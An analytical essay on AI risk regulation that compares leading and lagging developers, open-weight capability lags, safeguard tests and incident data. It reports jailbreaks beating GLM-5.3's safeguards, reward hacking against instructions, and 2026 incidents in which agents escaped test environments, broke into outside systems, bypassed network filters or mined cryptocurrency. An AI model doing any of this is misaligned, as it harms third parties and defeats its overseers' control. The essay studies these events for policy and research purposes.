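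When performance reaches a ceiling, smaller developers can catch up because better models bring little extra benefit. Programs could already recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so nobody has a meaningful lead at that task today. Dangerous tasks may have ceilings too. A model that can do everything an attacker needs is dangerous even if another company has a better one.

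Followers can also get a leader's capabilities without waiting to develop them independently. If a leader publishes its model's parameters, everyone gets the model's capabilities at once, and the leader can't take them back. Anyone who steals the parameters gets them too. A developer can also train its own model on the answers of a leader's model, which is called distillation. Investigators for the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) allege that much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee is a political body with an interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, capabilities spread more easily than safeguards do. Training on a leader's answers can give another model the ability to do a task, but it doesn't give the other developer the leader's monitoring staff, separate filters or power to ban users.

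The developer with the largest computing budget won't necessarily be the first to encounter a danger. Pilz and colleagues note that training AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3. A small laboratory with a specialised model could be the first to discover a biological danger, and a regulator that watched only the largest training runs would miss it.

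The capabilities of general models don't closely track the computation used to train them either. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. By its estimates, xAI used nearly eight times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored 147 and GPT-5, released a month later, scored 150. Less than six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 with about an eleventh of GPT-5's computation. If better algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months, an elevenfold reduction would take 32 months.

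These comparisons are rough, because Epoch regards its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative and the margins of error on the scores overlap. Still, followers seem to be catching up much faster than falling costs alone would allow. Distillation, published research, faster progress in algorithms, and developers preparing their models for the tests could each explain part of this.

### Few leaders and many followers

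Leading developers face unprecedented capabilities, but they usually have more staff and money for testing. If they keep their models closed, by not publishing the parameters, they can also monitor use and correct mistakes after release. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that frontier developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, but that these developers' incentives don't match the public interest. They therefore recommend that regulators begin mainly with broad principles and closely supervise how companies apply them.

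Lagging developers can read about dangers that others have found and reuse published tests. But they may have nobody to run the tests, and they may publish model parameters, which they can't take back. Lagging developers are also likely to outnumber leading ones.

The number of developers can matter more than how safe each one is. In an invented example, each of three leading developers has a 1% chance of a serious accident in a given year, and each of twenty lagging developers has a 0.3% chance. If the accidents are independent, the chance that at least one leader has an accident is 1 − 0.99³, or 3.0%. The chance that at least one lagging developer does is 1 − 0.997²⁰, or 5.8%. Each lagging developer is less than a third as likely as a leader to have an accident, but the lagging group is almost twice as likely to have at least one. With only ten lagging developers, the two groups would have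 about the same chance.

In the example, the expected number of accidents is 0.03 for the leaders and 0.06 for the others, but the leaders would cause more expected harm if their accidents were more than twice as severe. An accident could plausibly be that much worse if it involved a capability nobody had encountered before, since nobody would have prepared for it.

Which developers a regulator should inspect also depends on how many inspections it can carry out. If an inspection halves a developer's risk, inspecting a leader prevents 0.005 expected accidents and inspecting a lagging developer prevents 0.0015. A regulator that can carry out only three inspections should therefore inspect the leaders. With 23 inspections, it can cover every developer. Inspecting all the lagging developers then prevents twice as many expected accidents as inspecting all the leaders (0.03 compared with 0.015),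 though it takes almost seven times as much work. A regulator can therefore be right to examine each leader more closely and still spend more time on lagging developers overall.

Accidents at lagging developers may not be independent, because many companies build on the same open-weight models. If all twenty developers in the example shared one model with a 0.3% chance of a serious fault, the chance of any accident would be only 0.3%, but an accident would happen at all twenty. The expected number of accidents would still be 0.06. Failures that happen together are worse if the harm grows faster than the number of failures.

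Counting developers also understates the exposure, because anyone can run an open-weight model. Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Nobody can therefore estimate the total expected harm from these models with much confidence.

Cheap models also increase exposure. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that running a model through a long simulated attack on a company's network cost about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Claude. The DeepSeek model was weaker, but it would still produce more successful attacks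 for the same money if each attempt were more than a seventieth as likely to work as one with Claude. Extra attempts don't help, however, if a model lacks a skill that the attack requires.

### How far behind they are

Several organisations have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, usually by asking how long ago the best closed models were equally capable. Epoch AI once estimated the average lag at three months, and by May 2026 its estimate was four. AISI looked only at cyber abilities, as did Epoch AI in an October estimate on its *Open-weight models* page. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured both general and cyber abilities in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and later assessed GLM-5.3.

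| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026, cited by The Straits Times | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
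| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cyber ability seems to have narrowed. AISI warned that this didn't show whether open models would match the more recent jump made by Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came close on at least one test soon afterwards. According to The Straits Times, it built working attacks in 12% of its attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Mythos.

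Other tests gave different results. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate evaluations. But a November test by the company A Security found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 matched or beat five closed models at finding flaws planted in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* notes that the closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the test didn't include Anthropic's.

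A lag in months can also make the gap sound smaller than it is. The four-month lag Epoch found corresponded to an average of 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. If the leading models have just improved sharply, a follower may match the best model of a few months ago and still be far behind the current one.

Open-weight models are an imperfect proxy for lagging developers, because leading companies have published the parameters of some smaller models and some lagging developers keep theirs closed. But if the lag really is between four and seven months, lagging developers have very little time to learn from the leaders, and defenders have no longer than that to prepare. Within that time, a leader has to discover a danger and publish its findings, and a lagging developer has to read them and build a safeguard.

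### Tests of lagging developers' safeguards

CAISI found that some of GLM-5.2's safeguards worked. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried could hijack it. It also resisted attacks designed by an automated system for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as American closed models.

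GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Its developer had therefore reduced some known risks and left others largely alone. CAISI regards its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

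The British and American institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and reported that it was significantly weaker than the leading American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated 32-step attack with no active defenders, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which the institutes took as evidence that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it a way in. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

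The institutes published these findings on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the parameters. TechInformed reports that Moonshot then released them. So people outside the company had identified the risk, partly measured it and described it in public before the release. Moonshot may have judged the risk acceptable because stronger closed models were already available, but those models had safeguards that their developers could enforce.

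Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for more safety testing, according to The Straits Times. Fasano and colleagues still got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on the protected Claude models they tested. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so this result alone would be weak evidence, but Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 didn't refuse any of the offensive tasks in its tests.

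Irregular also found a different kind of problem, reward hacking. GLM-5.3 repeatedly copied computer code from memory to reach the right answer, even though Irregular had told it not to. Researchers had already documented reward hacking in leading developers' models, including OpenAI's. Lagging developers can inherit a leader's problems without inheriting a solution, and nobody yet has a complete solution to reward hacking.

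Public scrutiny doesn't always follow these results. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, published in August 2026, describes a voluntary White House framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk. The framework reportedly didn't cover open models at that point. Most governments are also poorly prepared to oversee open models. The World Internet Conference found that stable arrangements for data, supply chains, open-source AI and incident reporting were rare.

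Open models also help defenders. AISI uses them for some of its safety research, and organisations can run them without sending data to anyone. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. His objection seems right about hospitals, but it applies less to companies with their own security staff.

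### Comparing companies, and the case of Grok

The Future of Life Institute has experts grade AI companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The companies with the most capable models had the best grades, but no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The reviewers relied mainly on public documents and companies' survey answers, so a company that publishes little may get a worse grade than its practices deserve.

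The ranking is consistent with the idea that leading developers are more careful, but it doesn't show that being behind makes a company careless. Meta and xAI received low grades even though they had far more money than most lagging developers, so how much a company chooses to spend on safety matters as well as how much it can afford.

xAI's chatbot, Grok, shows what can happen when a company releases a product with a known harm. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on the social network X used Grok to edit photographs of women and children so that they appeared in underwear or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, examined a sample of Grok's images and estimated that it had produced about 3 million sexualised ones in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. These figures are extrapolations, and a count of images can't show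 which adults had consented. X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

People had known about this harm for years. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported finding almost 3,000 illegal AI-generated images of child abuse on a single forum. Fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X itself in January 2024. In August 2025 The Verge reported that Grok's video tool had produced topless videos of her without being asked for nudity. Other companies had already built filters against such requests, although people sometimes got around them.

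In terms of the stages of knowledge, people had already identified and explained the risk and had a partial control for it. Grok still caused harm on a very large scale, mainly because so many people could use it so easily. xAI wasn't far behind in general ability, so the case provides little evidence about lagging developers as a group. It is good evidence that a product shouldn't be treated as safe just because other companies have already encountered its dangers.

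### When agents left their tests

The most serious known accidents of 2026 happened at leading companies. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, accessed external computer systems without authorisation.

| What happened | Date of the event | Date of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests | From April 2026 | 30 July |
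| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber test | 11–13 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| An agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September |

The Hugging Face attack was unusually large. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency described Anthropic's incidents in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

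The dates don't support the claim that one of these companies should have learned from the other. Anthropic's incidents began in April, three months before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents carried out that attack more than two weeks before Anthropic disclosed anything, so it doesn't show that OpenAI ignored a published warning from Anthropic. Qazinform also reports that an OpenAI research model accessed a cryptocurrency wallet using a publicly known recovery phrase, but we can't place that event in the sequence without a date.

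Both companies had earlier warnings. OpenAI's September 2024 safety report on its o1 model described a cyber test in which the program the model was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a badly configured control system on the test network and used it to start a new copy of the program that revealed the answer. The model never left OpenAI's systems, but the episode showed that a capable agent may use any gap in a test's boundaries to get a better score.

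Another warning was available from a lagging developer before the leading developers' incidents began. In *Let It Flow*, a technical report that reached the news in March 2026, researchers connected with Alibaba described an agent that had opened an unauthorised connection from their training servers to an outside computer and used some of their chips to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either, and the researchers found out when a firewall raised an alarm.

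Anyone who read these reports therefore knew about the general hazard and the basic control, which is to check that a test environment is closed before running an agent in it. The scale and coordination of the Hugging Face attack were probably new. But the attack would have failed if the agents hadn't been able to reach the internet, even though nobody had predicted how they would cooperate.

The September incident is a better test of whether a company learns, because it followed both disclosures. OpenAI had already paused some training in August to strengthen its safeguards. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the affected training run and said it would also pause other tool use by its most capable models. An agent had again crossed a boundary, so the hazard remained. But contacting a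 chatbot is much less serious than breaking into a company, and this time OpenAI acted within days. One incident can't show how many others the new safeguards prevented.

The Straits Times reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies of deception, concealed failures and attempts to get around restrictions by agents built on Chinese models. Reuters found no evidence that such agents had escaped their operators' control on their own, as some agents had at American companies. Alibaba's case comes close to an exception, depending on what counts as escaping. The difference may also partly reflect who looks for incidents and who reports them. If an agent misbehaves on a private copy of an open-weight model, the model's developer may never find out, let alone the public.

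Even so, the record for 2026 supports watching leading developers more closely for accidents of this kind. Their agents were more capable, and at least OpenAI was running very large numbers of them. These reasons hold even when the hazard is familiar, and they will apply to a lagging developer once it runs equally capable agents on the same scale.

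## How the claim could be tested

The claim that known risks are less worrying combines at least three hypotheses, and any of them could be true without the others.

| Hypothesis | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning: harm per unit of exposure falls after somebody documents a risk | Harm per use falls faster than it does for similar risks that people documented only later | Harm per use doesn't fall, or falls just as fast for the risks documented later |
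| Spread: the fall extends to developers that didn't discover the risk | Other developers' harm per use also falls, or is low from the start | Only the discoverer improves |
| Severity: at equal exposure, undocumented risks cause more severe harm than documented ones | For the same amount of use, undocumented risks cause more severe harm | Documented risks cause as much severe harm, or more |

The argument for going easier on lagging developers depends most on the spread hypothesis.

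### Deciding what people knew beforehand

To test any of these hypotheses, researchers have to decide which risks people had documented before each incident. Hindsight makes this difficult, because a vague old sentence can look like a warning once a disaster has happened. Researchers can guard against this by giving coders only documents written before a certain date, along with a list that mixes harms that later happened with plausible ones that didn't. The coders mark which harms they find warnings about, without knowing which ones happened. If they find warnings about 60% of the harms that happened and 55% of those that didn't, the warnings showed little foresight.

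*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing study. Companies listed in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers used AI models to sort AI incidents and companies' risk disclosures separately into 24 types of risk, and checked samples by hand. In 45% of the 1,901 incidents they could match, a company involved had already disclosed that type of risk.

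The share of incidents with a known risk depends heavily on how specific a warning must be to count. In a sample of 94 matched incidents, an AI coder judged that 46 of the warnings described the harm for the same kind of system, while 43 described it only in general terms. For example, Microsoft's remark that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a general warning that its Bing chatbot would make things up. The share would be roughly 22% if only specific warnings counted, and 71% if a warning about any AI harm were enough.

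Allmendinger and colleagues also estimated how many matches would occur by chance by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. After shuffling, 54% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, still matched an earlier warning. The real figure was 62%, so the companies' warnings were only slightly better than chance. For harms to society, such as disinformation, the real figure was 1%, compared with 29% by chance. Companies may have known about these harms but left them out of their warnings because they didn't expect them to cost investors money.

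The study doesn't show whether documented risks are more or less dangerous than undocumented ones. Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, largely because it had long warned investors about crashes involving its driver-assistance features. The warnings didn't prevent those crashes, but we would need to know how many miles were driven to tell whether crashes became rarer.

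Researchers can avoid much of the hindsight problem by saving a copy of a developer's risk register, its list of identified risks, and scoring it against later events. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) makes a related comparison between the risks developers listed when they published models on Hugging Face and the incidents in a public database. Malicious uses, such as fraud, made up 22% of the incidents but only 4% of the developers' mentions of risk. The comparison doesn't test foresight, though, because many of the incidents happened before the developers wrote their lists. The small share of mentions also doesn't prove that developers overlooked fraud, since one clear mention is enough to document it.

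Researchers could compare a register with a simple alternative, such as a list of everything that went wrong the year before, so that it doesn't score well just for being long or vague. If the register predicts no more of the next year's incidents than the list does, it adds little to the public record.

### Comparing harm before and after

The obvious test of the learning hypothesis is to count incidents before and after someone documents a risk. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the year before and 5 in the year after. If the rate hadn't changed, each of the 15 incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either year. The chance of 5 or fewer falling in the second year would then be about 15%, so a drop from 10 to 5 is weak evidence that the rate fell.

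Four years at each rate would give 40 incidents before and 20 after. The difference is (40 − 20)/√(40 + 20), or about 2.6 standard errors, and a fall that large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Smaller improvements take much more data to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall at the usual 5% significance level (one-sided), researchers would need about 280 incidents before and 220 after. For a hazard that started at ten incidents a year, that would take about 28 years of data before and another 28 after.

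These calculations are valid only if incidents are independent. If they come in groups of four, perhaps because each faulty software update causes four accidents, then 40 and 20 incidents represent only 10 and 5 separate events, and the evidence is weak again.

Researchers also have to divide the number of accidents by the amount of use, because total accidents can rise even while each use becomes safer, as happened with driving.

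Documenting a risk can also teach people to recognise and report it. If people report half of 80 incidents before the risk is documented and all 40 incidents afterwards, the record shows 40 in both periods even though the number of incidents halved. Researchers can reduce this distortion by counting harms that somebody would record anyway, such as deaths, or by repeating the same test before and after the risk is documented.

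Another problem is that people often document a hazard after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. Several years of earlier records would show whether the bad year was typical.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues tried to measure incidents per unit of AI use. They combined public incident reports, lawsuits and companies' moderation records into one index, and measures of use such as user numbers and business spending into another. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

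The learning hypothesis predicts this, but the support is weak because the study has only three yearly figures and doesn't separate documented risks from undocumented ones. The size of the fall also depends on the measure. Public incidents per dollar of business spending fell by 91% over the two years, while OpenAI's moderation actions and reports per ChatGPT message fell by only about 12% from 2024 to 2025. Trout also works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in whether insurers see those risks as manageable.

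### Whether other developers benefit

Researchers can test the spread hypothesis by comparing leading and lagging developers' models at the same level of capability. Suppose a leader's model gave dangerous answers to 8 in 1,000 test requests when it first reached that level, and the leader then documented the problem and cut the rate to 2 in 1,000. If a lagging developer's model reaches the same level a year later with a rate of 2 in 1,000, that supports the hypothesis, while a rate of 8 in 1,000 would mean the lesson hasn't spread. Using the same requests for every model keeps exposure equal, although a dangerous answer in a test isn't the same as harm to a person.

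One audit that Allmendinger and colleagues cite comes close to this design. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that three companies' programs for identifying gender from photographs made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year, the three companies had cut their error rates for this group by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group.

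The audit supports the learning hypothesis and is some evidence against the spread hypothesis. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they may have been even worse then and improved since. Newspapers had also reported the results of the three named companies, which gave them a reason to improve that the others lacked.

It is harder to tell whether companies learn from one another when the whole industry changes at once. Microsoft warned investors about five types of AI risk in August 2018, but by the end of 2022 no more than 5% of the companies that Allmendinger and colleagues studied had disclosed any one of them. Disclosure rose quickly across many types of risk after the release of ChatGPT. ChatGPT is a much more likely explanation for that rise than Microsoft's example, but someone who looked only at 2018 and 2024 might credit Microsoft.

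An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could plant the same fault in the systems of 40 teams and give a random half of them another developer's report describing it. If 16 of the 20 teams with the report fix the fault and only 8 of the other 20 do, the report almost certainly helped. That would show that teams can use a report they are given, but not that a lagging developer would look for one or pay for the repair. Airlines and banks differed a good deal in how much they learned from others.

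Researchers can also plant faults to estimate how many real ones reviewers miss. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted faults (75%) and 30 real ones, and real faults are equally easy to find, there are about 40 real faults in total and about 10 remain. This method needs only one team of reviewers, while capture–recapture needs two to make a similar estimate. But researchers can plant only the kinds of fault they can imagine, so reviewers probably find a smaller share of the real ones.

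### Comparing severity

Public databases are a poor guide to whether undocumented risks cause more severe harm, because they miss some kinds of incidents more than others. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists the steps between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it, and the report has to be added to the database. Dramatic and novel incidents are more likely to end up in a database.

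In a hypothetical example, documented and undocumented risks each cause 10 severe and 90 minor incidents for the same amount of use. A database records all the severe incidents, half of the minor incidents that seem new, and a tenth of those that seem familiar.

| | Severe incidents recorded | Minor incidents recorded | Severe share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented risks | 10 | 9 | 53% |
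| Undocumented risks | 10 | 45 | 18% |

The two groups are equally dangerous, but counting all incidents would make the undocumented risks look almost three times as common, while looking at the average incident would make the documented risks look almost three times as likely to be severe. Researchers would get the right answer by counting only severe incidents per unit of use, if the database had captured them all.

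A study of incidents would probably miss harms that build up slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that harms such as growing dependence on an AI system rarely produce a single event that anyone can report. People may not notice such a harm for years, so the unknown risks left out would include some of those that matter most.

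Companies often control the worst risks first. A documented hazard may therefore look milder than an undocumented one only because the companies in the study control it, and it may still be the worse of the two at a developer that doesn't. Researchers should report severity separately for products with and without the relevant control.

### When catastrophes are too rare to count

No one can wait for 60 catastrophes to find out whether a safety measure works. Researchers have to count precursors instead, meaning smaller events that could lead to a catastrophe, and rely on a simple relationship:

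rate of catastrophes = rate of precursors × chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe

A fall in the number of precursors may not mean less danger if each one becomes more likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose AI agents break out of their test environments 100 times a year, and each escape has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The expected rate is 0.01 catastrophes a year. If better controls halve the number of escapes, but more capable agents raise the chance to 1 in 2,000, the expected rate rises to 0.025, two and a half times what it was.

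Trout and colleagues suggest that something like this may be happening with AI. They found fewer incidents per unit of use, but they think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. The lawsuits are only allegations, but the example shows why we can't tell from a falling incident rate how bad the worst case is.

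The inference from precursors to catastrophe also fails when the two have different causes. A factory can prevent hundreds of cuts and falls without making an explosion any less likely. The inference fails, too, when a control hides the precursors. If managers punish staff for reporting near misses, or developers train a model in a way that teaches it to conceal bad behaviour, fewer precursors are recorded but the danger remains.

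The most useful precursors share most of their steps with the catastrophe. An agent that gets past a network filter has completed one step of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, while a chatbot that gives a wrong date has not. Researchers can test the remaining barriers separately, for example by checking whether an agent that reached the internet could obtain a password. They would still have to guess whether any barrier they couldn't safely test would hold.

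### What current data allow

The two best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database, compiled largely from news reports, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which groups news stories about the same event and is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Allmendinger and colleagues combined them with a third collection and found 9,001 separate incidents from 2016 to September 2026. That is easily enough to study which harms attract attention, but the collections don't record how much people used each system.

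*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database with official collision reports to check how well it tracks real events. California requires companies testing driverless cars to report every collision within ten days. The database mostly reflected what journalists covered, and from 2019 to early 2025 its monthly number of incidents was only weakly correlated with the number of collisions reported to the state (0.12).

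The researchers used the mileage figures to calculate incidents per million miles. From December 2020 to November 2024, this rate seemed to fall while the number of database incidents stayed roughly steady, but the fall could easily have been chance (p = 0.27). Abraham and colleagues propose that experts interpret such data, but in their own demonstration they assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe. That assumption may be reasonable for monitoring, but researchers testing the learning hypothesis can't make it.

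Data on AI agents have similar limits. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent failures and vulnerabilities. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of observed attacks and accidental failures, but in only 5 of the 285 from vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. Agents would therefore appear safer if researchers published more demonstrations. Kumar and colleagues say that the registry can't be used to estimate failure rates or to judge whether controls work.

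The AI Incident Database could help test the spread hypothesis. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains that editors can label an event as a variant of an earlier incident with similar causes and harms. Researchers could use these labels to count how often a documented failure recurs at a different company. They would still need data on how much the systems are used, and they would miss repeats that journalists no longer considered news.

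Reporting laws should provide more complete records. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a draft of the EU code of practice also committed developers to explaining the chain of events and the root cause. Those explanations would help coders judge whether anyone had documented the cause beforehand. But the reports go to the authorities, so outside researchers may never see them.

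California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. The office is due to publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. The law covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so many lagging developers fall outside it. Even for those it covers, an anonymised summary wouldn't show whether a company had repeated another's accident.

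Large developers could already test the learning hypothesis on their own products, because they have records of failures and use. They could publish how many failures of each documented type occur per million conversations, starting before they introduce a control and using the same detection method throughout. Outsiders would need access to the records to check the results. Nobody has such records for open-weight models that people run on their own computers.
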